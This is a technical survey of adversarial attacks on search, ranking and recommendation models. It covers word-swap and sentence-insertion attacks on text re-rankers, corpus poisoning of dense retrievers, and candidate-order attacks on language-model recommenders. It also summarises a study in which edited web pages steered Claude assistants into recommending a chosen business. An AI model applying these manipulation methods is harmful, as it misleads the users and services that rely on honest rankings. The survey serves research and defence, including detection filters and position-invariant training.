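A large move may still leave the list unchanged. In the example of the three candidates on a line, a query at (0.4, 0) can move 5 units straight up without changing their order. The goal of moving a point far is more useful to defenders, since all four ranking attacks depend on moving a point. Zhou and colleagues use it to generate examples for adversarial training.

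Another goal is to put an incorrect picture in first place. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attack visual place recognition models with this goal. Robots and self-driving vehicles use these models to find their position by comparing a camera's picture with a database of photographs whose locations are known. On most of the test data, a photograph counts as correct if it was taken within 25 metres of the camera.

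The attack increases the score

s = 0.1 + distance to the nearest correct picture − distance to the nearest wrong picture,

where the wrong pictures are the five that were originally closest to the query. Suppose the nearest correct picture is at 0.5 and the nearest wrong one at 0.9, so that s is −0.3. A defender training the model with a hinge loss would use max(0, s), which is zero here and stays zero for any small change. An attacker who tried to raise that loss would get no gradient on the very queries that the model answers most confidently. Kira and colleagues therefore raise s itself. The hinges in the attacks of Zhou and colleagues cause no such trouble, because they go flat only once the attacker has succeeded.

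The attack uses only five wrong pictures, but another picture in the database may end up closest to the altered query. Kira and colleagues therefore judge success by ranking the whole database again.

Attacks also work on current models built on large networks, not just on the small networks of 2020. Two such models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, are built on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures. On four test datasets, SuperVLAD's top result was correct for 69% to 92% of unaltered queries and BoQ's for 75% to 94%. An attack with a budget of 1/255, which changes each colour value by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, reduced these figures to 0% for SuperVLAD and at most 0.2% for BoQ.

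These figures measure how often the top result is wrong, but not how far it is from the true location. A photograph taken 30 metres from the camera and one taken across the city both count as failures, though a robot may recover easily from the first mistake but not the second. To measure the danger to navigation, an evaluator could report the error as the distance between the true and retrieved locations.

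The harm from pushing the correct result out of first place depends on how people or programs use the list. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), which attacks searches between images and text, argues that the correct item may have dropped only to second or third place, with little effect on the system. It therefore also reports how often the correct item falls out of the top five and the top ten. These measures make sense for a shop, where people look at several results, but a program that acts only on the first result gets no benefit from a correct one in second place.

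Ranking two candidates is a classification problem. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested whether models match people's judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a third. The two pictures' similarities to the third serve as class scores, so the researchers could attack the third picture using APGD with the cross-entropy loss. One version of CLIP matched people's judgments 85.1% of the time on unaltered pictures, but 0% of the time under an attack with a budget of 4/255. Guessing would have given 50%, so the attack reversed the model's rankings.

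Content filters can also depend on image search, by comparing an uploaded picture with known safe and unsafe examples. An attacker who uploads a picture controls the query and wants an unsafe picture to pass as safe. The order of the retrieved pictures doesn't matter as long as they lead the filter to the wrong label. Croce and colleagues found that standard models detected unsafe pictures with over 90% accuracy, but with less than 40% when an attacker could alter each picture within a budget of 8/255. A version of CLIP trained to resist attacks kept 75% accuracy.

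## Attacks on text search and product recommendations

An attacker who wants a web page or product description to rank higher in a text search has to change its words. Readers can see every edit because words are discrete, whereas a pixel's brightness can change by one step in 255 without anyone noticing.

### Retrieval and re-ranking

Comparing a query closely with millions of documents would take too long, so most search systems work in two stages. As Liu and colleagues describe in their survey of robust search, a fast retrieval model picks a small set of candidates, and a slower re-ranking model then orders them.

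Retrieval may use BM25, an older formula that scores each document by the query words it contains, or dense retrieval, which compares a vector for the query with a vector for each passage. The re-ranker is usually a cross-encoder, a neural network that takes the query and one document together as input and returns a score. A dense retriever gives a passage the same vector whatever the query, so an attacker can design one passage to match many queries. A cross-encoder's score depends on the exact query, so attacks on it usually target one query at a time.

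The attacker's document has to get through both retrieval and re-ranking. Most tests of re-rankers start with documents that retrieval has already selected, so their success rates cover only re-ranking.

Re-rankers also differ in how many documents they process at once. A pointwise model scores each document on its own, so editing one leaves the others' scores unchanged. A pairwise model takes two documents and predicts which better matches the query. A listwise model, often a large language model, processes many candidates in one prompt, so editing one can change the others' scores. The same terms also describe training, and a model trained on pairs may still score documents one at a time when used.

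### Limits on edits

Researchers replace the norm budget with several limits on the text. The simplest is the number of words changed or added, but the share of the text this represents depends on its length. In MS MARCO, a standard collection of web text, the average passage has 58 words and the average full document has 1,129. Changing 20 words alters about a third of the passage but less than 2% of the document.

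Another limit is fluency, usually measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Garbled text has a much higher perplexity.

The edit also has to preserve the document's message, because the attacker wants people to read it. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) calls the promoted document the payload for this reason. Researchers usually check whether the message has changed by turning both versions into vectors and measuring their similarity, which can miss small but important changes. For example, replacing "safe" with "unsafe" once in a long page would probably have little effect on its vector. Adding a sentence leaves the original text intact, although the new sentence could still contradict it.

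### Swapping words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, replace words with synonyms. Their attacker sees only the order of the results. The attacker sends queries to the target and trains a surrogate on the lists that come back, treating the top result for each query as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant. The surrogate provides scores f, and the attacker tries to reduce

Σ max(0, 1 − f(q, d) + f(q, d′)),

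where q is the query, d is the promoted document and d′ runs over its rivals. This is the hinge loss from image search with scores in place of distances. It reaches zero when d beats every rival by at least 1.

The gradient of this loss shows which words matter most. The attacker picks up to 50 of them in a long document, or 20 in a passage, and moves their vectors using PGD without the projection step. The moved vectors no longer correspond to real words, so the attacker replaces each word with the synonym whose vector is closest to the moved one. After each swap, the attacker submits the new text to the target and keeps the swap only if the document ranks higher.

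Wu and colleagues attacked documents ranked 11th to 100th for 200 queries. Their method, PRADA, moved 96.7% of long documents up at least one place by changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of passages by changing 7.8%. Overwriting part of the text with the query's words, an old spam trick, did the same for 93.1% of long documents and 99.5% of passages.

The gradient seems to contribute less than trial and error. When Wu and colleagues moved the word vectors at random instead of using the gradient, the attack still raised the rank of 94.7% of long documents. When they skipped the final trial-and-error step and inserted the words nearest to the moved vectors, it raised the rank of 39.6%. That version also removed the restriction to synonyms, so the lack of trial and error may not explain the whole drop.

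### Adding a few words

In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) put a short string of words, called a trigger, at the start of a passage. Their method, PAT, also uses a surrogate, but trains it on pairs of documents. For each query, they take 29 documents from the target's list and record which document in each possible pair ranks higher, giving 406 pairs. About 77% of the surrogate's top ten results were also in the target's top ten.

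The attacker builds a six-word trigger one word at a time, looking for words that maximise

ranking score + 0.1 · log-probability + 0.8 · next-sentence score.

The log-probability comes from a language model and is higher for fluent text. The next-sentence score is another model's estimate of how likely it is that the trigger and the passage belong together.

The researchers took the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries. On MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, triggers raised passages by 373 places on average, but only 15.2% reached the top 100 and 4.6% the top 20. Without the two terms that make the trigger look natural, 33.4% reached the top 100, more than twice as many. Copying the query to the start of the passage worked far better than any trigger and put 68.4% of passages in the top 20.

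The copied query was also much easier to notice. Three annotators judged 70% of the passages with PAT triggers to be normal, compared with 10% with a copied query and 12% with triggers made without the naturalness terms. They rated the queries as slightly more fluent than PAT's triggers (4.78 out of 5 against 4.35), but the queries stood out because they were unrelated to the text that followed.

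### Adding whole sentences

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, add a sentence that connects the document to the query. In their method, IDEM, a language model called BART writes up to 500 candidate sentences of at most 12 words. The attacker tries each one at every sentence boundary, so a document with five sentences has six possible places and up to 3,000 altered versions. The attacker keeps the version with the highest value of

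α · coherence + (1 − α) · relevance.

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 for documents ranked 51st to 100th and to 0.1 for the lowest-ranked documents. The lower value favours relevance over smooth reading. A surrogate model estimates relevance but does not help write the sentences, so even a poor imitation of the target is useful.

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) generates adversarial text without a surrogate model. It converts the document's sentences into vectors, moves them step by step towards the query's subject and converts the results back into text. A limit on the movement keeps the new text close in meaning to the original. The attacker then inserts this text into the document.

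CRAFT, the method in *Led to Mislead*, trains a language model to write the added sentence. The training has three stages:

1. A language model reads the query, the document and the five top results, and proposes sentences. The researchers insert them, check the document's new rank and ask for improved versions, for up to five rounds. A sentence may not answer the query or repeat it, but must use at least five key terms from the query and the top results.
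2. A second language model learns to reproduce the sentences that raised documents the most.
3. This model then learns from pairs of its own sentences, one that put a document in the top ten and one that narrowly failed to.

If the model gives probability p⁺ to the successful sentence in a pair and p⁻ to the other, the loss in the last stage, leaving out a scaling constant, is −log σ(log p⁺ − log p⁻), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two sentences are equally likely and 0.11 when the successful one is nine times as likely. The stronger of two versions of CRAFT moved 25.6% of documents ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten before this stage and 44.5% after it.

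Bigdeli and colleagues compared all five methods on MS MARCO passages, with MiniLM as the target. The table shows how many documents reached the top ten and how many places they rose on average. Unaltered passages had a perplexity of 45.1.

| Method | From 51st–100th: top ten | Average rise | From 996th–1,000th: top ten | Average rise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2% | 13 | 0.0% | 76 | 118.4 |
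| PAT | 1.4% | −3 | 0.1% | 80 | 54.7 |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 49 | 8.3% | 781 | 43.7 |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 58 | 10.7% | 829 | 40.0 |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 60 | 22.2% | 941 | 42.5 |

EMPRA's average rise of 829 places takes a typical low-ranked document from about 998th to only about 169th.

The test queries were unusually hard. The first stage of CRAFT had failed on 125 of 1,000 queries, and all 125 were among the 200 used for testing. A random sample would have contained about 25. This may be one reason EMPRA does so much worse here than in its own paper, which reports moving 96% of the higher-ranked documents and 65% of the lowest-ranked into the top ten. On a separate set of 200 queries from 2019, CRAFT moved 79.5% of the higher-ranked documents into the top ten and EMPRA moved 78.7%. For the lowest-ranked documents, the figures were 56.9% and 44.2%. CRAFT therefore has a clear lead only on the lowest-ranked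 documents.

The researchers write that CRAFT needs no access to the target once trained. Its results still depend on some trial and error, however, because in use it generates several sentences, tries them in different positions and keeps the version that a ranking model places highest.

Text written to fool MiniLM also fooled other models. CRAFT's success rate on the higher-ranked documents was 43.1% against ELECTRA, another cross-encoder, which is almost the same as against MiniLM. It fell to 19.0% against RankZephyr, a language model that ranks candidates as a list. RankZephyr may be harder to fool, but the researchers had chosen the sentences for their effect on MiniLM, so an attacker who chose them using RankZephyr would presumably do better.

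AttChain, which has a language model rewrite the document in several steps, changed twice as much text as CRAFT did but moved only 34.5% of the higher-ranked documents into the top ten. Bigdeli and colleagues warn that this much rewriting can change the document's message.

### One passage for many queries

The attacks described so far promote an existing document for one query. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, instead adds new passages to the collection, designed to appear for as many queries as possible. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, although it changes only the collection being searched, not the training data or the model.

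The attack exploits a property of the dot product. If a is the passage's vector and q₁ to qₙ are the query vectors, then

(q₁·a + … + qₙ·a) / n = ((q₁ + … + qₙ) / n)·a.

The passage's average score over all the queries is therefore its score against the average of the query vectors. An attacker can collect typical queries and search for words that move the passage's vector towards their average. The passage can then come up for many different queries, as the altered picture in the earlier section did for thousands of captions.

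A single inserted passage may not outrank the genuine passages for very different queries. Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best genuine passage for each scores 0.8, and an inserted passage has a vector of length 1. The best compromise is (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0.71 on each query and ranks below the best genuine passage for both. With two inserted passages, one for each query, each can score 1 on its query and rank first. Zhong and colleagues therefore divide the queries into clusters and make a passage for each cluster.

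Dense retrievers trained on labelled queries were harder to attack than others, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time with up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. The passages also worked in collections of financial documents and forum posts, on queries that the attacker had never seen. However, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* points out that the method assumes access to the full set of training queries.

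Later attacks relax that assumption. *Led to Mislead* describes an attack by Li and colleagues that needs no queries and works on the passages' vectors instead of their words. Another study by Li and colleagues made Zhong's method faster by aiming at the centre of each cluster, but found that passages made for one retriever worked poorly against others.

An inserted passage can do harm even if it is nonsense, because it displaces a useful result. Promoting a product or a false story is harder, because readers have to understand the text, and a passage that must match thousands of queries has little room left for a message.

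### The order of candidates in a prompt

Attackers can use fake user profiles to corrupt the training data of recommenders that learn from shoppers' behaviour. A language model that ranks products from a list in its prompt has a different weakness, because the order of the list can affect its ranking.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, gave language models a user's history and 25 candidate items, and ranked the items by the average log-probability of the words in each item's text. Most language models process a prompt from left to right, so an item's score can depend on what comes before it. Without changing the model or the items' descriptions, the attacker chose an item the user had shown no recorded interest in, submitted the candidates in 50 random orders and kept the order that ranked the chosen item highest.

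On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the attacker reordered the candidates and got 27.3% of the chosen films into the top five of a model with 3 billion parameters. This figure overstates the attack's effect because it includes films that were usually in the top five already. A position-invariant model, designed to ignore the order of the candidates, still put 15.7% of the chosen films in its top five. Among films whose average rank was outside the top five, reordering moved 12.0% into the top five on the ordinary model and none on the position-invariant one.

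The position-invariant model gives every candidate the same position number and restricts which parts of the prompt can influence each other. This lowered recommendation quality from 0.829 to 0.784, where 1 is a perfect top ten. Scoring each film separately also blocked the attack but lowered quality further, to 0.763. Zhang and colleagues got most of the protection by penalising the model during training whenever two orders of the same candidates produced different scores. This reduced the attack's success from 12.0% to 0.7%. Training on shuffled lists without the penalty reduced it only to 11.7%.

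Reordering succeeded much more often on Amazon products, up to 57% of the time for books. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on position when it has less information about the items. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, were not consistently safer.

The attacker in this study is a client of a ranking service who sends it the list of candidates. A seller with one product on the list normally does not control the list. A dishonest company that passes a shop's candidates to the service would, and so would anyone who could tamper with the list in transit.

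### Promotion through web pages

A seller can usually edit a web page, and assistants that search the web read such pages before making recommendations. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested how far one altered page can change a recommendation. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in a named city and saved the pages the models found. They then edited one page that mentioned a chosen business and gave the models the saved pages, including the edited one, in the original order.

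One language model generated edits, which did not have to be true, and another extracted the business's rank from the new answer. The loop stopped when the business ranked first or after 20 attempts.

The business never came first in 160 runs with the unaltered pages, and in seven of the eight combinations of question and model it was originally missing from the list. Editing the pages brought it to first place in 62 of 124 trials. When Caville and colleagues reused the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time (93.6% for Haiku and 58.3% for Sonnet).

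Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, so an attacker who could not check the model's answers and try again would do much worse. The trials also used only four questions, and success rates across the eight combinations ranged from 26% to 100%, so the 50% figure is at best a rough guide.

The experiment also gave the assistant the altered page directly. On the live web, it would first have to find the page again and choose to read it. Caville and colleagues cite other research in which attacks that worked on directly supplied text failed to get through retrieval and re-ranking.

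### Optimisation or attack

Much of the editing that businesses do to rank higher is legitimate. Wu and colleagues define web spam as manipulation intended to mislead search engines into ranking pages higher than they deserve. Deciding what a page deserves is difficult because a good edit can make the page more useful and so earn it a higher rank.

A rise in rank is an error only if the text has not become correspondingly more relevant, just as a change in a regression model's prediction is an error only if the true value has not changed as much. If a hotel adds its check-in times and then ranks higher for "late check-in", the higher rank is correct. If it adds a sentence that mentions late check-in without giving any times, it gains the same advantage without helping anyone. CRAFT's sentences are of this second kind, because its rules forbid them to answer the query.

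Word substitution is harder to classify. A writer who replaces "automobile" with "car" because more people search for "car" does what PRADA does, without making the page worse. Whether the substitution is harmful depends mostly on the page. In the tests of PRADA, nearly all the promoted documents were irrelevant to the query, so almost any large rise in rank was undeserved. A study of relevant pages would need people to judge how useful each page was before and after the edit, and would count as an attack only the part of the rise that the page's usefulness didn't justify.

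A website may also lose its gains from editing its pages when several sites optimise theirs at once, according to results from C-SEO Bench, a benchmark cited by Caville and colleagues. Success rates from tests with a single attacker may therefore overstate what a seller would gain when competitors also edit their pages, though users could still end up with worse pages.

### Detecting manipulated text

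Search engines can look for signs of manipulation in a document's text. This leaves the ranking model unchanged, unlike adversarial training or certified defences such as CertDR and RobustMask. Older spam filters look for query words that appear suspiciously often. At the strictest setting Wu and colleagues tried, such a filter caught 99.4% of documents stuffed with query words but only 19.2% of those altered by PRADA.

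Stricter spam filter settings catch more attacks but also flag more legitimate pages. In tests of PAT, a spam filter caught between 4% and 86% of triggers, with the share rising as the researchers tightened the threshold. Suppose one page in 1,000 is manipulated, and a filter catches 90% of manipulated pages and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. Among 1,000 pages, it would flag about 51, of which at most one would be manipulated.

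Perplexity filters catch clumsy text, including triggers made without a fluency limit, but they do little against whole sentences written by a language model. In the comparison of the five methods, passages altered by IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT had a lower average perplexity than the originals, so a filter that removed the least fluent passages would tend to remove unaltered ones first.

Two studies differ on how noticeable PRADA's changes are. In its own paper, people judged 85% of the altered documents to be untouched, close to the 88% for the originals. In the later comparison, PRADA more than doubled the perplexity and roughly quadrupled the number of grammar errors. The results probably differ because the human judges read full documents, while the later study used short passages, where each awkward synonym stands out more.

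Bigdeli and colleagues also used a classifier trained to recognise well-formed sentences, which accepted CRAFT's passages more often than those of EMPRA or AttChain. A word-based spam filter flagged CRAFT's passages about as often as unaltered text. Neither detector checks whether a passage answers the query or whether its claims are true, so a fluent false claim that a restaurant is the best in the city would pass both. A filter that examines only the items' text would also miss an attack that reorders a list of candidates, because the text doesn't change.

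## Attacks that see only the model's output

A black-box attacker has to use the model's outputs to work out how to change an input. The output rule determines how much the attacker can learn from each output, as the linear model with weights (3, 4) shows.

If a linear model with two inputs reports a price, an attacker can copy it with three queries. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 0, 3 and 4, which gives the attacker the constant term and both weights. If the model is instead a spam filter that applies a threshold of 4 to the same score, those inputs return "legitimate", "legitimate" and "spam", and many other models would return the same labels. Even unlimited queries would not reveal the scale of the scores, because weights of (6, 8) with a threshold of 8 produce the same label for every input. If the model ranks products, each list shows which products scored higher but not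 by how much.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees a score F can measure its slope by finite differences, raising and lowering one input number by a small amount h:

∂F/∂x_i ≈ [F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

where e_i is 1 for input i and 0 for the others. This takes two queries per input number, or 2d queries for a gradient in d dimensions. The house-price model needs four. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, so a single step of PGD would take 536,406 queries.

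Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their estimate is

g = (1/n) · Σ u_j · [F(x + σu_j) − F(x − σu_j)] / 2σ,

where σ is a small constant, n is the number of directions and each u_j is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For a linear score, the fraction equals w·u_j. Entry i of each term is then w_i·u_i² plus products of different random numbers. The square averages 1 and the products average 0, so g averages w. It costs 2n queries, whatever the size of the picture.

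With few directions, the estimate is very rough. For a linear score with 268,203 inputs, 25 directions give a cosine of about 0.01 between g and the true gradient. The attack still works because the errors differ from step to step and mostly cancel, while the components along the true gradient add up. An attacker also doesn't need the whole gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite evidence that getting the sign right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries is enough for success rates above 70% on standard image data.

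Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using random target labels and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, about a 46th of the number the pixel-by-pixel method needs to estimate one gradient.

### When some scores are missing

Many services report scores for only the top few labels. If the target label is not among them, the attacker cannot see its score and has nothing to estimate a gradient from. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by starting from a picture of the target class. To make a photograph of skiers come back as "dog", the attacker does the following:

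1. Start with a photograph of a dog, so that "dog" is on the list.
2. Move every pixel towards the photograph of the skiers, as far as possible without losing "dog" from the list.
3. Use random-direction estimates to raise the score for "dog".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture is within the budget of the skiers and "dog" comes first.

The attack worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels and published no list of its classes. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the attack made the service label a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. The demonstration used only this picture, so it does not give a success rate.

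For services that return no scores, the researchers made a substitute score. They add random noise to the picture many times and measure the share of noisy copies that still get the target label. This share changes gradually even though each label is all or nothing. Each gradient estimate uses 50 points, and each point needs 50 noisy copies, so one step takes 2,500 queries.

The table compares the three attacks on Inception-v3. The last column shows their cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price that Clarifai, another image service, charged at the time.

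| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label shows only which side of a decision boundary an input is on. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that already has the wrong label, however different it looks from the original input, and move along the boundary towards that original.

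Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack starts from random noise or a picture of the target class. Each round, it takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original picture the same, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new picture, and otherwise it returns to the previous one. When the sideways steps are small enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps.

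After enough queries, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, their median squared size was less than half the Carlini-Wagner attack's and a third larger than DeepFool's. But the Boundary Attack wastes queries, because a rejected step provides no information except that it failed.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected steps as well. Suppose the linear spam filter blocks the message (1, 0.5), which scores 5, and the attacker knows that an empty message, (0, 0), gets through. One round of the attack has three stages:

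1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker repeatedly halves the stretch between the two messages. The filter accepts (0.5, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.375) but blocks (0.875, 0.4375), and the search closes in on (0.8, 0.4). This point is 0.224 from the original message.
2. **Estimate the direction.** The attacker tries many small random changes u around this point and averages φ·u, where φ is 1 if the filter accepts the message and −1 if it blocks it. The average points straight across the boundary, here along (−0.6, −0.8), the opposite direction to the weights.
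3. **Step across.** The first step is as long as the current distance to the original, and the attacker halves it until the filter accepts the result. Here the full step works and gives (0.67, 0.22).

A new search between this point and the original message ends at (0.84, 0.37), which is 0.205 from the original. The smallest possible distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, 1/5 = 0.2, so one round with a perfect estimate has removed most of the excess distance. In practice the estimate is noisy, and the attack uses 100 random changes in the first round and more in later ones.

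The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation for ResNet-50 on 100 photographs.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| A chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| A chosen label | HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

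A perturbation of size 0.8 changes each colour value by about half a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Making the model output a chosen label is much harder, partly because the attack starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class and may get stuck on a part of that class's boundary far from the original image.

More recent attacks need far fewer queries when any wrong label counts as success. Some limit the search to perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down. They flip the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keep the flips that reduce the distance to the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues improve the starting point by building noise from the frequencies present in the picture, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, this noise changed the label at an average ℓ∞ size of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise. With a limit of 50 queries, their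 attack succeeded 32.5 percentage points more often than the previous best attack.

These methods also work on other output types, because they need only a yes-or-no test of success. Brendel and colleagues note that the test can be almost anything, provided the attacker has one input that passes it. An attacker could check whether a price estimate has moved by more than £20,000, and a seller could check whether a product is on the first page. Reducing a price to a yes or no, though, discards most of the information the attacker can see.

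### Reordering a truncated list

A shopper who searches with a picture typically sees the top results without their distances. For the order attack, which puts chosen items in a chosen order, Zhou and colleagues replaced the distance-based loss with short-range ranking correlation, which can be computed from the visible list alone. Each pair of chosen items scores 1 if both are visible and in the desired order, and −1 otherwise. The correlation is the average over all pairs.

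Suppose the desired order is A, C, B and the list shows A, B, C. The pairs A–C and A–B are right and C–B is wrong, so the correlation is

(1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3.

If the attacker's next change pushes C off the list, both pairs that include C score −1 and the correlation falls to (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. The penalty for missing items serves the same purpose as the extra term in the white-box attack, which keeps items near the top. When all the items are visible, the measure equals Kendall's τ.

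Like a rank, the correlation has no useful gradient of its own. Random-direction estimates still work because they compare points some distance apart and average over many of them, so the attacker can use PGD with the estimated gradient.

The attack is harder when the attacker sees less of the ranking, especially with many items. With 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 4/255, one such method reached a correlation of 0.229 for 25 product photos when the attacker could see the whole ranking, 0.130 with only the top 50 visible and 0.025 with only the top 25. For five items, cutting the list to 50 made no real difference.

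A larger budget can also make the attack worse, even though it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. With five items and a visible list of 50, another method's correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.152 when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. This is probably because large changes push most of the chosen items off the list. Every pair then scores −1, and further small changes don't show the attacker how to bring the items back.

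Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on JD SnapShop, the image search service of a large Chinese online retailer, which returned 50 products per query and allowed each user 500 queries a day. In one example, they used 200 queries in under three minutes to put the top five products in exactly the order they wanted, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. The service also returned similarity scores, but the researchers ignored them to make the test harder.

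That example was better than average. Over larger samples, with 100 queries per picture, the mean correlation on JD SnapShop was 0.187 for ten items and 0.039 for 25. On Microsoft's Bing image search, with a budget of 8/255, it was 0.452 for five items, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. A random order averages zero when all the items stay visible, so the attack achieved almost nothing on 25 items. It also failed on queries for which JD SnapShop gave many products identical scores.

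In all these query attacks, the attacker sees the effect of each change immediately. But a seller who alters a product photo may have to wait for the shop to process it before seeing its new rank, so even a few hundred trials could take a long time.

### Copying a recommender from its lists

An attacker can use the target's outputs to train a surrogate instead of probing the target for each attack. Ranked lists are useful training data because they can carry much more information than labels. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits, while an ordered list of 100 films from a catalogue of 3,416 can carry more than 1,100.

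Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied recommenders that predict a user's next choice from past ones. They had no real user data, so they generated fake histories by querying the target model. The attacker submits one random item, receives the top 100 recommendations, adds one of them at random to the history, and submits the longer history to repeat the process. These histories resemble those of real users, who also tend to choose from the recommendations they see.

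If s_i is the surrogate's score for the item in place i of the target's list, and r_i is its score for a randomly drawn item, the training loss is

average of max(0, s_(i+1) − s_i + λ₁) + average of max(0, r_i − s_i + λ₂).

The first part of the loss trains the surrogate to keep neighbouring items in the target's order, and the second trains it to keep listed items above random ones, with λ₁ and λ₂ as the margins. If λ₁ is 0.5 and the surrogate scores the first two items 2.0 and 2.3, that pair adds 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.8 to the loss.

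With 5,000 fake histories, the surrogate's top ten shared an average of 5.7 items with the target's, compared with 4.5 when the histories were made of random items. Surrogates were much better where the target had plenty of data, sharing up to 7.5 items for films but as few as 2.9 for beauty products. An attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. The best of three surrogate designs shared an average of six items across all the targets.

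Yue and colleagues then used the surrogates to choose items to add to a user's history, for example through malware, so that the target would recommend a particular product. They measured success with a score that is 1 if the product always comes first and 0 if it never reaches the top ten. For films of middling popularity, adding ten films raised this score from 0.037 to 0.902 on one recommender. For the least popular video games, adding two games raised it from 0.000 to 0.017. For films, attacks computed on the surrogate of this recommender were 95% as effective as attacks computed on the target itself, but for beauty products they were only 56% as effective.

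Two details of the method make the threat look larger than it is. The evaluation ranks each item against only 100 random others, so a film that comes first could still be around 34th in the full catalogue. The budget of 5,000 counts whole histories, but the attacker needs a new list after nearly every item, so 5,000 histories of 200 films require about a million lists. Later research may have reduced that number. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites one extraction attack that needs only a few examples and another that uses language models.

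### Transfer between models

An attack computed on a surrogate is less likely to work on the target model when the attacker wants a particular label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test in which only 18% of targeted examples made on a group of public networks produced the intended result on Clarifai. A targeted example has to land in the region of the chosen label, which may lie in a different direction for each network, whereas an untargeted one only has to leave the region of the correct label. The attacks on commercial vision-language models in early 2026 showed that transfer has improved since that test.

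The type of output determines how closely the surrogate must match the target, and in what respect. A surrogate price model that values every house £20,000 higher than the target does has the same gradient as the target, so the constant error doesn't weaken the attack. A surrogate classifier needs decision boundaries similar to the target's. A surrogate ranker needs to order items with similar scores as the target does, so attackers of text rankers train surrogates on the ranked lists the target returns.

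Attackers can combine queries to the target with information from a surrogate model. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses surrogate gradients to guide a label-only search, and its method outperformed 13 earlier attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that surrogate gradients help less when the surrogate's architecture differs greatly from the target's.

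### Rounding, hiding scores and limiting queries

Rounding a model's output usually hides the effect of small changes to the input, but not of large ones. Suppose a website rounds its house prices to the nearest £10,000. If an attacker raises and lowers the first feature by 0.001, the two unrounded prices differ by £600, and the displayed prices are usually the same. With a change of 0.1 in each direction, the unrounded prices differ by £60,000. Rounding alters that difference by at most £10,000, so the attacker still gets the slope to within a sixth. The slope is less accurate if the model is strongly curved. In that case, the attacker can treat the point where the displayed price changes as a boundary and follow it as if it separated two labels.

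Brendel and colleagues point out that adding randomness to the model disrupts gradient estimates too. Randomness can also make HopSkipJump fail, because one wrong output can send its binary search to the wrong place. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers whose outputs vary at random.

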